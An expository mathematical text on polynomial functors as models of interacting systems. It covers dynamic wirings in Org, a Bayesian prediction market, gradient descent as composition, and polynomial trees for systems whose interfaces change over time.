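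This offers another way to model the person who gets on a bicycle. If the person's outputs are leg and arm movements, they are the same on foot and on the bicycle, and mounting it changes only which object receives them. If the outputs are actions such as "steer left", the person needs a new interface. The choice depends on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary.

No single part has to control the wiring. Niu and Spivak describe a network of cells in which each cell observes a fixed number of neighbours, but the states of all the cells together determine which ones. They also ask readers to connect two robots that hear each other's signals only within a certain distance. In one variant, the outer interface is y^{[0,5]}, so an outsider sets that distance at each step to any number from 0 to 5.

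### The internal hom

The wirings from p to q can themselves be the positions of a polynomial. This is the internal hom:

[p, q] = Σ y^{D(φ)}, with one term for each map φ: p → q,

where D(φ) is the set of all pairs (i, d) of a position i of p and a direction d of q at the position φ(i). Smithe reads the positions of [p, q] as encoding wirings, and the directions at φ as the data needed to pass inputs to a system wired by φ. A direction records what flows through the wiring in one step: i is the output that p sends out, and d is the input that comes back from outside.

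For the coin jar and its owner in the previous section, [p, q] has 23,698 positions, one for each map. The map in that section's table has eight directions, four for a needy owner and four for a greedy one, because each can receive any of four coins. A content owner adds no directions because the jar is then closed.

The evaluation map [p, q] ⊗ p → q applies a wiring to p. If the positions of [p, q] and p are φ and i, the output is φ(i). When an input d arrives, φ translates it into an input for p, and the system with interface [p, q] receives the pair (i, d).

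In this way, a third system can hold the wiring between two others. In Spivak's 2020 version of the assembly example, unit A has the interface Xy and sends a signal from a set X, and unit B has the interface y^X and receives a signal from X. A person has the interface 2y and shows "attach" or "separate". If X = {0, 1}, the two units together have the interface 2y². A map from 2y² to y chooses what B receives for each signal from A, so there are four maps: copy the signal, flip it, always send 0, or always send 1. These maps are the positions of [Xy ⊗ y^X, y], and each has two directions, one for each signal A might send, so [Xy ⊗ y^X, y] = 4y².

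The person's control over the units is a map from 2y to 4y². It sends "attach" to the copying wiring and "separate" to "always send 0". B needs the 0 as a default value when nothing is connected to it. Both directions translate back to a tick, so this person doesn't see what passes between the units. A person with the full interface 4y² could show any of the four wirings and would see each signal from A.

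In the version in Niu and Spivak's book, the units instead show whether they are attached, and B accepts a signal from X only while attached. The person's command goes to both units, which change their states and show the result at the next step. This avoids the default value but delays the connection by one step, and again leaves arbitrary entries for cases where only one unit is attached.

The example of the person is an instance of a general rule. For any polynomials r, p and q, the maps r ⊗ p → q correspond one to one to the maps r → [p, q]. Wiring a system r alongside p therefore means letting the positions of r select wirings for p. Niu and Spivak apply this to a robot with the interface p in an unknown environment r. The environment affects the robot only through the position of [p, q] it selects, so the robot's states can include a guess about that position without a model of the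 rest of the environment.

For the robot with interface y⁴ + y in a closed system, [y⁴ + y, y] = 4y². At each step, an environment with this interface selects the image that the robot will receive if its eyes are open, and then receives whether they were open or shut. Spivak's research proposal calls [p, y] the universal control interface for p, because it outputs what p takes in and takes in what p outputs. This interface is always a monomial, even when p is not. A system with this interface must choose a reply to every position of p before it receives p's current position.

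### The fixed table

Spivak (2026), in *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, calls a map of polynomials a "static coupling pattern". The term applies even when the buyer switches suppliers, because the table of eight entries that determines the buyer's source stays the same at every step. Whenever the three systems show the same positions, the buyer receives the same widget, however often a supplier has let it down. That history can affect what the buyer receives only if the buyer's state records it and leads the buyer to name the other supplier.

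The list of parts and their polynomials are also fixed. If a third supplier enters the market, the modeller needs a new map, 3y^W ⊗ Wy ⊗ Wy ⊗ Wy → y, whose table has 3 × 2³ = 24 entries for two kinds of widget. The buyer can choose only among connections the modeller has put in the table.

The internal hom lets us relax the first of these restrictions. Spivak observes that a fixed wiring is the same as a one-state machine with interface [p₁ ⊗ … ⊗ pₖ, q]. If the machine has more states, signals passing through the wiring can change the table itself. The polynomials p₁, …, pₖ and q stay the same, and replacing them takes a further construction.

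## Wiring that changes with experience

A wiring with several states can record the signals that pass through it and change its connections accordingly. Suppose the buyer from the previous section no longer names a supplier, so its interface is y^W and the wiring determines whose widget the buyer gets. Blue widgets work and red ones are faulty. The wiring has two states, 1 and 2, and delivers the widget from the supplier whose number matches its current state. It stays in the same state after delivering a blue widget and switches after delivering a red one.

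| Step | State of the wiring | Widgets shown by suppliers 1 and 2 | Buyer receives | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | blue, red | blue | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | red, blue | red | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | red, blue | blue | 2 |

The suppliers show the same widgets at steps 2 and 3, but the buyer receives a red one at step 2 and a blue one at step 3. Under a single map of polynomials between these interfaces, the buyer would have to receive the same widget both times.

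### Arrows in Org

Wirings of this kind are the arrows of a structure called **Org**, whose objects are polynomials. Spivak introduced it in *Learners' Languages*, where one version calls it **Sys**. Shapiro and Spivak developed it further in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories* (2022), and Spivak renamed it **PC** in *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (June 2026).

An arrow from p to q in **Org** is a coalgebra for [p, q], the polynomial whose positions are the wirings from p to q. It consists of:

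- a set S of states;
- an action, which gives for each state s a map act_s: p → q, the wiring in use in that state;
- an update, which gives for each state s a function upd_s from pairs (i, d) to S, where i is a position of p and d is a direction of q at act_s(i).

In the buyer example, q is y and p is y^W ⊗ Wy ⊗ Wy, which is 4y² when there are two kinds of widget. There are then 2⁴ = 16 maps from p to q. Each map has four directions, one for every pair of widgets the suppliers might show, so [p, q] = 16y⁴. A wiring with two states has 16 × 2⁴ = 256 possible entries for each state, so there are 256² = 65,536 such wirings.

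Spivak compares an arrow in **Org** to an officer in charge of an organisation. The officer decides how the employees send information to each other and to the outside world, watches what they do and how the world responds, and rearranges them accordingly. The officer observes only the employees' outputs, not their hidden states, and so cannot tell a supplier whose machines are about to fail from a healthy one until a red widget appears.

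Systems and the connections between them are both arrows in **Org**. A fixed wiring is an arrow with one state, and a machine with interface p is an arrow from y to p, because [y, p] is the same as p.

This also means that a changing wiring can be redrawn as a fixed one. By the correspondence between maps r ⊗ p → q and maps r → [p, q], an arrow with state set S amounts to a single map Sy^S ⊗ p → q. For the buyer, the additional system has the interface 2y², which outputs the number of the current supplier and receives the number of the next one. The table that connects this system to the others never changes. The modeller can describe experience as changing either the wiring or the state of an additional part, depending on where they draw the boundary between parts and connections. The advantage of **Org** is that the modeller can leave p unchanged and treat the memory as part of the connection.

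### Composition and nesting

Suppose one arrow runs from p to q with states S, and another runs from q to r with states T. Their composite runs from p to r, and its states are pairs (s, t). It acts by applying act_s and then act_t. When p shows the position i and the direction k of r arrives from outside, the composite updates as follows:

1. act_s sends i to a position j of q.
2. act_t translates k back into a direction d of q.
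3. The outer wiring updates t using (j, k).
4. The inner wiring updates s using (i, d).

Each layer thus changes in response to what reaches it. The outer wiring receives only the summary j that the inner wiring passes on, not i.

Composites in **Org** keep a separate state for every layer, so a company of teams of workers has a more complicated description than a company of workers. To remove layers when they don't matter, Shapiro and Spivak define a dynamic category as an ordinary category with a polynomial p_a for each object a, in which the arrows from a to b are the states of a changing wiring from p_a to p_b. The identity arrows must act as identity maps and never change. The composite of two arrows must act as their wirings do in sequence, and updating the composite must give the same result as updating the two arrows and then composing them.

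A dynamic operad applies the same idea to wirings that combine several systems into one. An operad is like a category except that its arrows can start from a list of objects. The simplest case has one interface p and, for each number n, a set of states for wirings that combine n systems with interface p into one system with the same interface. That system can then be one of several combined into a larger system. Shapiro and Spivak's general recipe for making any categorical structure dynamic is to replace its sets of arrows with coalgebras of this kind.

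### A prediction market

Shapiro and Spivak's main example of a dynamic operad is a prediction market. Let X be a finite set of outcomes. A forecast γ assigns every outcome a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Let Δ⁺ be the set of all forecasts. Each forecaster has the interface Δ⁺y^X, which means it outputs a forecast and then receives the actual outcome. The market has the same interface, so from outside it looks like another forecaster.

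For a market with N forecasters, the state is a list μ of N positive weights that add up to 1. The weights represent how much the market trusts each forecaster relative to the others. The action has two parts. The market's forecast for an outcome x is the weighted average Σ μᵢγᵢ(x), and when the outcome arrives, the market passes it to every forecaster. The update multiplies each weight by the probability that its forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and rescales the results so they add up to 1:

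new μᵢ = γᵢ(x)μᵢ / Σⱼ γⱼ(x)μⱼ.

Suppose two forecasters with equal weights assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to an event, so the market's forecast is 0.6. If the event happens, the new weights are 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 2/3 and 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 1/3. If it doesn't happen, the new weights are 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1/4 and 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 3/4. After the event has happened once, the same two forecasts produce a market forecast of 2/3 instead of 0.6.

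This is Bayes' rule if each weight is read as the probability that its forecaster has the right model. The weights can also be read as shares of money. The example draws partly on Kelly betting, in which a gambler divides a stake among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. At the market's odds, the more confident forecaster's stake grows by a factor of 0.8/0.6 = 4/3, so its share of the money rises from one half to two thirds.

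The rule also has to give people the same weights whether they are grouped into a team or belong to the market directly. Suppose the forecast of 0.8 comes from a team of two people with equal weights, who say 0.9 and 0.7. When the event happens, the team updates its internal weights to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 9/16 and 7/16, while the team's weight in the market becomes 2/3. We can instead treat all three people as direct members of the market, with starting weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

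| Forecaster | Forecast | New weight through the team | New weight as a direct member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team member 1 | 0.9 | 2/3 × 9/16 = 3/8 | 0.225 / 0.6 = 3/8 |
| Team member 2 | 0.7 | 2/3 × 7/16 = 7/24 | 0.175 / 0.6 = 7/24 |
| Independent forecaster | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 |

The two methods agree because the team's forecast, 0.8, multiplies the team's weight in the market and divides the weights inside the team, so it cancels. Shapiro and Spivak prove this for any number of teams of any size.

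Many reasonable-looking rules fail the same test. A more reactive market might square each probability before multiplying, so that good forecasters gain influence faster. With the same numbers, the independent forecaster would end up with a weight of exactly 0.2 if the other two people formed a team, and about 0.198 if they didn't. The independent forecaster's influence would therefore depend on how the others were organised. Such a rule doesn't give a dynamic operad if weights combine by multiplication, as they do in the paper.

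### Gradient descent

Neural networks learn in a similar way, although here the learner is the wiring itself. A unit in a network takes in numbers, puts out numbers, and has adjustable parameters. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps in the direction that most reduces the error. Backpropagation computes this direction by passing error signals backwards from the output.

**Org** began as a way to describe this process. Brendan Fong, Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras had earlier defined a "learner" from a set A to a set B as a set of parameters with three functions. The first computes an output in B from an input in A, the second updates the parameters when a training pair (a, b) arrives, and the third sends back a "request", an element of A that would have been a better input. Learners connected in series need these requests because only the last one receives the correct output. In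 *Learners' Languages*, Spivak shows that learners are exactly the coalgebras for [Ay^A, By^B]. The parameters are the states, and the first and third functions together form the action.

Shapiro and Spivak give a version for gradient descent. The interface for one number is essentially ℝy^ℝ, where the position is the number and the direction is an error signal for how the number should change. A unit with m inputs and n outputs has a differentiable function f and a list a of parameters. Its action sends the input x forwards to f(a, x), and sends the error signal e backwards, multiplied by the transposed derivative of f with respect to x. Its update multiplies e by the transposed derivative of f with respect to a, scales the result by a small constant ε, and adds it to the parameters.

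A unit that multiplies its input x by a single parameter a computes f(a, x) = ax. When it receives an error signal e, it passes back ae and changes its parameter to a + εxe. Suppose two such units are connected in series with parameters 2 and 3, the input is 1, the correct output is 7, and ε = 0.05. The output is 6, so the second unit receives an error signal of 1.

| Unit | Input | Parameter | Output | Error signal received | Error signal sent back | New parameter |
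|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.15 |
| Outer | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3.1 |

The next output for the same input is 2.15 × 3.1 = 6.665, which is closer to 7. If we instead treat the pair as a single unit that multiplies its input by the product of two parameters, gradient descent gives the same new values. The chain rule guarantees this agreement for any differentiable functions, and Shapiro and Spivak use it to prove that gradient descent respects composition. Units can also run side by side, so a whole network counts as one large unit with all the parameters of its parts.

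The state in this construction includes the function f, the number of parameters, and the parameter values. The update changes only the values, so a network can learn new weights but can't add a layer.

### Smooth adaptive arrangements

In the gradient-descent example, the error signal comes from outside the network. In *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, Spivak builds a source of such signals into the wiring and uses it to treat learning and physics together. The parts have outputs in a space M⁺ and inputs in a space M⁻, and the outer interface has N⁺ and N⁻. These are manifolds, spaces such as a line or the surface of a sphere on which calculus works. A smooth adaptive arrangement then consists of:

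- a vector space Q of parameters, with a "response" that converts slopes into steps;
- an output map Q × M⁺ → N⁺;
- an input map Q × M⁺ × N⁻ → M⁻;
- a potential U: Q × M⁺ × N⁻ → ℝ.

The potential U assigns a number to the current situation, such as the loss in learning or the potential energy in mechanics. Its slope produces signals that change the parameters and travel to connected parts. U depends on the parts' outputs and on inputs from outside, but not on the signals the arrangement itself sends. In Spivak's reading, a system's interior can have preferences over the system's inputs, and its exterior can have preferences over the system's outputs.

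These data don't determine how the system moves, so Spivak adds an "integrator" to specify what the system stores and how it takes a step. A configuration integrator stores only the parameters, while a phase integrator also stores their momentum. For example, suppose a particle on a spring with potential q²/2 is released at rest from q = 8. A configuration integrator could reduce q by q/4 at each step, while a phase integrator could reduce the momentum by q/4 and then add the new momentum to q.

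| Step | q without momentum | q with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.375 | −1.625 |

Without momentum, the particle settles towards zero; with momentum, it overshoots and swings back. Spivak obtains corresponding results for any finite network of particles joined by springs, where the configuration integrator gives a discrete version of the heat equation and the phase integrator gives a discrete version of the wave equation. Applied to a neural network, the configuration integrator gives gradient descent with backpropagation. If the response is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the potential, the configuration integrator gives Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as the gradient to choose its steps.

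The paper's main theorem on dynamics is that, once the integrator is fixed, the behaviour of a composite system follows from the behaviour of its parts. This extends the nesting results for **Org** from two hand-built examples to a large class of systems. One system in this class consists of a predator and a prey species that share one potential but respond to it with opposite signs, which produces the Lotka–Volterra equations for how their populations rise and fall.

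Some physical and biological connections don't fit the framework, because each arrangement must yield a definite next state. A rigid rod between two particles, for example, can appear only as a very stiff spring. One-way influence is easier to include, because a response may map some slopes to a zero step. This lets a controller act on its environment without the environment affecting the controller's settings. The framework also allows a finite list of modes, such as training and inference, each with its own input map and potential, but the modeller must supply the list.

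### The source of the learning rule

Shapiro and Spivak call their mathematics an "accounting system". In their introduction, they consider whether the motives that organise two people into a writing partnership are of the same nature as those that organise each person's body. They don't claim this, because they can't give a reasonable account of it, but they offer the mathematics to anyone who wants to try.

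The term also fits the examples. Bayes' rule and gradient descent are much older than **Org**, and the modeller supplies them from outside. One of the buyer's 65,536 wirings has the buyer leave a supplier after every working widget and stay after every faulty one, and **Org** doesn't rank it below the sensible rule. The nesting requirement excludes some rules, such as the market rule that squares probabilities, but it doesn't require a rule to learn anything, so a market that never changes its weights satisfies it. Spivak likewise notes that the formalism of smooth arrangements "does not prescribe how these data should be chosen".

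*Learners' Languages* offers a way to state a learning rule precisely. It defines a logical proposition about machines with a given interface as a set of behaviour trees that contains every subtree of each of its members. A machine that satisfies the proposition now will therefore continue to satisfy it whatever inputs arrive. "This unit follows gradient descent" is such a proposition. It requires every node of the tree to show a wiring of the form f(a, –) with the matching backward pass, and every branch to lead to the parameters that the algorithm prescribes. This is useful for specifying a learner, since one can ask whether a particular wiring obeys a rule, but whoever writes the proposition still has to choose the rule.

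An agent modelled in this way can learn which sources to trust and how to combine their signals, but it can't gain or lose a source. The market's update takes N weights to N weights, so no forecaster can join. Every forecast gives every outcome a positive probability, so no weight reaches zero and no forecaster drops out. Shapiro and Spivak impose that condition partly to prevent a permanent loss of reputation. The modeller could drop it, but a forecaster with zero weight would still have to submit forecasts. More generally, the wiring changes but p and q do not, so a sensor that loses a channel keeps its old interface, even if the wiring has adapted to ignore the missing readings.

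## Interfaces that change as they are used

In February 2026 Spivak published a construction for systems whose interfaces change as they interact. It gives each system a polynomial tree instead of a single polynomial. The tree has one polynomial for the first round of output and input, another for each way that round can go, and so on, possibly forever.

Suppose a light sensor accepts dim or harsh light, and harsh light permanently ruins it, after which it accepts only a tick. The sensor's tree starts with y². After dim light, the next polynomial is again y², with the same two possibilities, but after harsh light every later polynomial is y.

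### The universe polynomial

A coalgebra for p gives each state a position of p. To give each state a polynomial instead, we need a polynomial whose positions stand for polynomials. Spivak builds such a polynomial by composition.

Substituting q for y in p gives the composite p ∘ q. For example, (y² + y) ∘ (y³ + 1) = y⁶ + 3y³ + 2 (Spivak, 2020). A position of p ∘ q consists of a position of p and, for each direction there, a position of q. A direction of p ∘ q consists of a direction of p followed by a direction of q. The composite therefore describes one round of interaction through p followed by one through q. In the example, choosing y² and then assigning y³ to one of its directions and 1 to the other gives a term y³, because only the branch assigned y³ continues.

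The universe polynomial u has one position for every set in a collection U, called a universe. The directions at each set are its elements:

u = Σ y^A, with one term for each set A in U.

U can't contain every set, because there is no set of all sets, but a modeller can choose a U large enough for the problem. A position of u ∘ u is a set A together with a set B_a for each element a of A. These are exactly the data that specify a polynomial, with A as the set of positions and B_a as the set of directions at a. The directions of u ∘ u at this polynomial are the pairs (a, b), where a is an output and b is an input that the system accepts after a.

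If U contains only three sets, with zero, one and two elements, then u = y² + y + 1, and u ∘ u has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 positions. Each position represents a polynomial. One of these polynomials has no positions, three have one position (1, y and y²), and nine have two, counting y² + y and y + y² separately. The position for y² + y has three directions, because a system with that interface can go through three different rounds. This universe is too small for Spivak's theory, which also needs U to contain the sums and products of its members.

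A coalgebra for u ∘ u is a set of stages with a function that assigns each stage a polynomial and a next stage for every output paired with an input allowed after it. The sensor has two stages, "intact" and "ruined". Unfolding a stage gives a polynomial tree, and these trees form the terminal coalgebra for u ∘ u, just as behaviour trees form the terminal coalgebra for p. A polynomial tree describes what machines may do, so each node carries a polynomial and has a branch for every allowed output-input pair. A behaviour tree branches only on inputs because it describes one machine, whose state determines the output at each node.

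For a tree p, let p.root be the polynomial at its root, and let p.rest(i, d) be the tree that follows output i and input d. A constant tree has the same polynomial at every node, so it describes a system whose interface never changes.

### A login protocol and a stem cell

In Spivak's server protocol, the positions are a user's requests and the directions are the server's replies. The interface is y² + 1 before login and changes to String y^String + String y^Int + 1 after a successful login, where String is the set of texts and Int is the set of whole numbers.

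| Stage | Request | Reply | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| logged out | login | success | logged in |
| logged out | login | failure | logged out |
| logged out | quit | none | none |
| logged in | query, with a text | a text | logged in |
| logged in | set, with a text | a number | logged in |
| logged in | logout | none | none |

A failed login leads back to the same tree, so the user can try again any number of times. To lock the account after three failures, a modeller could use three copies of the "logged out" stage. The first two failures would each lead to the next copy, and the third to a stage where the user can only quit. All three copies have the polynomial y² + 1, but their trees differ, because a tree also determines which interfaces can come later.

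In Spivak's next example, a stem cell can become a neuron, stay as it is or die. Let L be a set of chemical concentrations. The cell releases one concentration and senses three others through its receptors, so its first interface is Ly^{L³}. The concentrations it releases and senses determine its next interface.

For example, suppose L = {low, high}, so the stem cell's interface is 2y⁸, and suppose the cell becomes a neuron if all three receptors sense "high", dies if all three sense "low", and otherwise remains a stem cell. The neuron might have two receptors that work only while it is resting, which gives the interface {resting}y⁴ + {firing}y. This interface is mode-dependent, but the neuron never changes it, so its tree is constant.

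A dead cell also needs an interface, which should be y. The polynomial 0 has no positions, so no state of a machine could show one, and the polynomial 1 would halt every cell running in parallel with the dead one.

### Maps between trees

A map from a tree p to a tree q consists of:

- a map of polynomials from p.root to q.root;
- for each position i of p.root and each direction e of q.root at j = forward(i), a map from p.rest(i, d) to q.rest(j, e), where d = back_i(e).

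The map wires the current interfaces together, and each round of interaction leads to a new wiring between the next interfaces. Since the definition refers to itself, Spivak builds maps from finite approximations. The only approximation of depth 0 contains no information. An approximation of depth n + 1 consists of a map between the roots and an approximation of depth n for each pair of next trees. A complete map is a sequence of approximations, one for each depth, each extending the one before.

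Maps can be used to compare protocols. Spivak describes a read-only client that can't use "set", so its interface after login is String y^String + 1. The map from the client's tree to the server's sends each client request to the same request on the server and returns every reply unchanged. A successful login moves both trees to their "logged in" stages, and a failure returns both to the start. No client request maps to "set", which is allowed because a map need not reach every position of its target.

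A map in the other direction has to translate "set" into some command. It could turn "set" into "logout", which has no replies to translate, but then any attempt to change the data would end the session. The existence of a map therefore doesn't mean that one protocol is a restricted version of the other.

Maps of trees also advance both trees by exactly one round at a time. A program with the constant interface String y^String, which only lets its user send queries, therefore can't log in to the server unnoticed, because the user's first query would have to become a login or a quit, and a login's "success" or "failure" would have to come back as the text of an answer. *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (Aberlé, 2026) relaxes this restriction, though its polynomials don't change. There, a program that implements one interface may call another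 zero, one or many times before it answers.

A map from the constant tree of y to a tree p is a complete strategy for producing outputs, because it specifies an output at the root and another after every possible sequence of inputs. Spivak illustrates this with chess. The positions are White's legal moves and the directions are Black's replies, and both change as the game proceeds. A map from the constant tree of y to the chess tree gives White a way to play without ever running out of legal moves. A map from the chess tree to the constant tree of y gives Black a reply to every move, which is possible only if those replies never let White give checkmate.

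Maps can also describe how changing parts make up a stable whole. In Spivak's example, three stem cells form an organ whose outer interface is always Ly^L, with one total concentration as output and one signal from the surroundings as input. The cells together start with the interface L³y^{L⁹}, since they release three concentrations and have nine receptors. The first wiring combines the three concentrations into one and distributes the outer signal among the receptors. The distribution can depend on what the cells release, for example by favouring cells with a low output. When the cells change, the map has to supply a new wiring.

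With two concentrations, the first wiring goes from 8y⁵¹² to 2y². Suppose one cell then becomes a neuron, one remains a stem cell and one dies. Their combined interface is

(y⁴ + y) ⊗ 2y⁸ ⊗ y = 2y³² + 2y⁸,

and the next wiring goes from this polynomial to the same 2y². If a dead cell had the interface 1 instead, no wiring could connect the halted cells to an organ that still accepts inputs. The organ could then exist only if the wiring never sent any cell the signals that kill it.

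Even with y, a map from the cells to the organ is weak evidence that the cells do the organ's work. If all three cells die, their combined interface is y, and the rest of the map is a strategy for choosing the organ's outputs based on all later inputs. The wiring alone can then produce any behaviour that Ly^L allows. A modeller who wants the organ to depend on its cells must restrict the wirings, just as the supplier example needed an extra rule to stop widgets appearing from nothing.

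### Combining trees

Trees and their maps form a category called **PolyTr**. It includes polynomials as constant trees, and maps of polynomials as maps that use the same wiring at every node. But a map between constant trees can also change its wiring from round to round. The buyer's rule for leaving a supplier after a faulty widget, which required a wiring with two states in **Org**, is a single map in **PolyTr**.

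The parallel product of two trees has the parallel product of their roots as its root, and after each round it continues as the parallel product of the trees that follow. Each part's next interface depends only on its own output and input. Wirings between trees also form a tree, the internal hom [p, q]. Its positions at the root are the maps from p.root to q.root, and what flows through the chosen map determines the next pair of trees and hence the next set of possible wirings. As in **Poly**, maps r ⊗ p → q correspond one to one to maps r → [p, q]. This correspondence is Spivak's main theorem about **PolyTr**, and it makes **PolyTr** a monoidal closed category. One system can therefore control the wiring between others while all of their interfaces change.

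The sum p + q of two trees, by contrast, offers every output of p and q in the first round, then continues as whichever tree the output came from. If the robot that can shut its eyes has the constant tree of y⁴ + y, it can open and shut them at any time. If it instead has the sum of the constant trees of y⁴ and y, the root is still y⁴ + y, but its eyes stay open or shut as they were in the first round.

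Spivak notes that **PolyTr** lacks finite products because the products in **Poly** do not carry over to trees. Products in **Poly** give a single set of states two control panels, since a map r → p and a map r → q always combine into one map r → p × q. With trees, when an input arrives through panel p, r and p both move on, but q stays where it was because panel q was unused. The map r → q only describes what happens when r and q move together, so it contains no wiring from the new tree of r to the old tree of q.

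The theory has no product for overlaying two interfaces that both change, such as a robot's tools and a remote operator's controls, on the same body. A partial substitute exists when one of the two panels never changes. An input through the fixed panel leaves the whole interface as it was, and an input through the other advances that panel's tree. The theory can therefore describe a robot with a permanent off switch and a changing set of tools.

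### Changing interfaces with memory

A map of trees must specify a wiring for every possible history, so it is impractical to write out for a system that learns. **Org** avoids this by using states, and Spivak extends it to a larger structure, **OrgTr**, whose objects are polynomial trees.

An arrow from p to q in **OrgTr** has a set S of states. In the first round, it acts and updates its state like an arrow in **Org** from p.root to q.root. The round also determines the next pair of trees, for which the arrow has another rule of the same kind. If S has only one state, the arrow is a map in **PolyTr**.

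**Org** embeds in **OrgTr** as the arrows that run between constant trees and use the same rule at every node. The embedding also preserves the comparisons between arrows, since a function between two state sets respects the wirings and updates in **Org** exactly when it does in **OrgTr**. **OrgTr** is larger even if no interface ever changes, because its rules can vary over time. For example, if a neural network learns in smaller and smaller steps, its state in **Org** has to include something like a step counter, while in **OrgTr** the rule at each node can have its own step size.

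Spivak's main example is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator tries to tell these images from real ones. In an existing training method called progressive growing, the generator first produces small, coarse images and later moves to higher resolutions. The interface for an image with N pixels is N copies of ℝy^ℝ in parallel, with pixel values as outputs and error signals as inputs. If the images grow from 16 to 64 pixels, the interface changes from ℝ¹⁶y^{ℝ¹⁶} to ℝ⁶⁴y^{ℝ⁶⁴}.

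The tree for these images uses the error signals to determine when to increase the resolution. If the error signals, taken as a vector, have length greater than a threshold ε, the resolution stays the same. If the length is smaller, which Spivak interprets as a sign that learning has converged, the tree moves to the next resolution. At the highest resolution, the tree becomes constant.

The generator is an arrow in **OrgTr** from a constant tree for the random numbers to this growing tree. The discriminator is an arrow from the growing tree to a constant tree for a single number, the image's score. Their composite has fixed interfaces at both ends, and the changing interface is internal to it. The composite's states combine the parameters of both networks.

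The existing method increases the resolution after a set number of steps, so in a tree, every branch from a node leads to the same next tree, whatever the error signals. Spivak suggests that the adaptive version could save computation and avoid growing too soon, but calls the example speculative and has not implemented it. Small error signals also don't reliably indicate convergence, since a discriminator that rejects every generated image with near certainty can leave the generator with almost no signal to learn from.

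The example also shows a restriction in **OrgTr**, which is that the set S is the same at every node. The generator's states must therefore have room from the start for all the parameters used at the highest resolution. In practice, progressive growing adds new layers during training. **OrgTr** allows the interface to grow, but a modeller must represent those layers as parameters that do nothing until the network uses them.

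### Trees and mode-dependence

In 2020 Spivak had already proposed using ordinary polynomials to model "dynamical systems whose interfaces change in time". One example is a robot with the interface y^{A₁A₂} + y + By. It can receive signals from A₁ and A₂ together, receive only a tick, or show an output from B while receiving only a tick. A large enough polynomial might therefore replace a tree.

Any polynomial tree can be flattened into one polynomial by adding up the polynomials at all its stages. Each position of the sum is a stage together with a position that the system can show there. The login protocol becomes

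(y² + 1) + (String y^String + String y^Int + 1).

A machine that follows the tree is also a machine on the flattened polynomial, as long as its state includes the current stage, so the tree allows no behaviour that an ordinary polynomial doesn't. The flattened polynomial also allows many machines that don't follow the tree, such as a user who sends queries before logging in.

The sensor's flattened polynomial is {intact}y^{dim, harsh} + {ruined}y^{tick}, or y² + y for short. Suppose a machine has one state for each interface. Dim light, harsh light and the tick can each lead to either state, so there are 2³ = 8 such machines.

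| Dim light leads to | Harsh light leads to | Tick leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | ruined | ruined | the damage rule holds |
| intact | intact | ruined | light never causes damage |
| ruined | intact | ruined | only dim light causes damage |
| ruined | ruined | ruined | any light causes damage |
| either | either | intact | a ruined sensor recovers (4 machines) |

The polynomial tree allows only the machine in the top row. The difference grows if machines can have more states. There are 42 behaviour trees for y² + y when the trees are cut off after two rounds of input, but only one of them follows the polynomial tree.

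A comonoid with no arrow from "ruined" back to "intact", like the one for the jammed eyelid, makes damage permanent but doesn't enforce the rule for which light causes it. It therefore allows the machines in the first four rows.

The tree therefore adds an enforced law for how the interface changes. A modeller could instead keep the flattened polynomial and state the law separately. Aberlé does something similar for software, using polynomials as the interfaces of programs and a second layer of "dependent polynomials" as their specifications. A specification sets out what must be true before each call and what the result must satisfy. When programs are wired together, the proofs that they meet their specifications combine into a proof for the whole, a result Aberlé has formalised in the proof assistant Agda. One application is to show that if a program starts in a state with a certain property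 and only writes states with that property, it will never read a state without it.

If a modeller used this approach for the sensor, they could write down a machine that recovers from damage, but couldn't prove that it meets the specification. With the tree, such a machine doesn't fit the interface. The separate specification is more flexible, because the modeller can change the law without changing the interface, or compare machines that obey different laws.

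The law also simplifies wiring. In the earlier example of two joined blocks, the wiring needed arbitrary entries for the case where only one block has snapped. We can instead give each block a tree that starts with Fy^{F×F} and changes permanently to y^F when the block's own force and its neighbour's force add up to 100 or more. The wiring sends each block the other's true force, so both trees change in the same round. A map of trees needs wirings only for the interfaces it can lead to, so it needs no entries for the case where only one block has snapped.

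### Fixed futures, hidden causes and chance

A polynomial tree contains every interface the system could ever have and specifies which exchanges lead to each one. If the system is a person who might get on a bicycle, the tree can include pedalling and steering only on the branches where the person gets on, but the modeller still has to anticipate the bicycle.

The list of interfaces can be infinite. For example, a tree could add an input to the interface after every round, from y to y² to y³ and so on. But the rule that generates the list is fixed at the start. An agent can steer towards a listed interface by choosing its outputs, but it can't add a branch to the tree. If someone invents a tool that the modeller didn't foresee, the universe U may well contain suitable sets of outputs and inputs, but the model needs a new tree before any agent can use the tool.

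The next interface also depends only on the outputs and inputs exchanged so far. Two sensors with the same tree and the same history must have the same interface, even if one has a hidden crack. The crack can change the interface only by first changing what the sensor outputs. The modeller could, for example, give the intact sensor the interface 2y², with the positions "fine" and "failing", and have every input after "failing" lead to the damaged interface. A sensor that fails without warning would have to keep its old interface, as in the theory of single polynomials.

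Transitions are also deterministic, so the same output and input always lead to the same next interface. Suppose harsh light ruins the sensor one time in ten. A modeller can split "harsh" into two inputs, "harsh and harmless" and "harsh and damaging", which gives the intact sensor the interface y³. The environment must then supply each input with the right probability, even though the chance of damage may depend on the sensor's construction.

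In the June 2026 paper on learning and mechanics, which keeps interfaces fixed, Spivak represents chance with a polynomial called rand. Its positions are probability distributions over finite sets, and its directions are the possible outcomes. A POMDP with observations O, actions A and rewards R then becomes a coalgebra for

Oy^A ∘ rand ∘ Ry.

Each state outputs an observation and receives an action. It then outputs a probability distribution and receives one of its outcomes, which determines the reward and the next state. Spivak suggests that rand might also allow random parameter updates in neural networks, but leaves this for future work.

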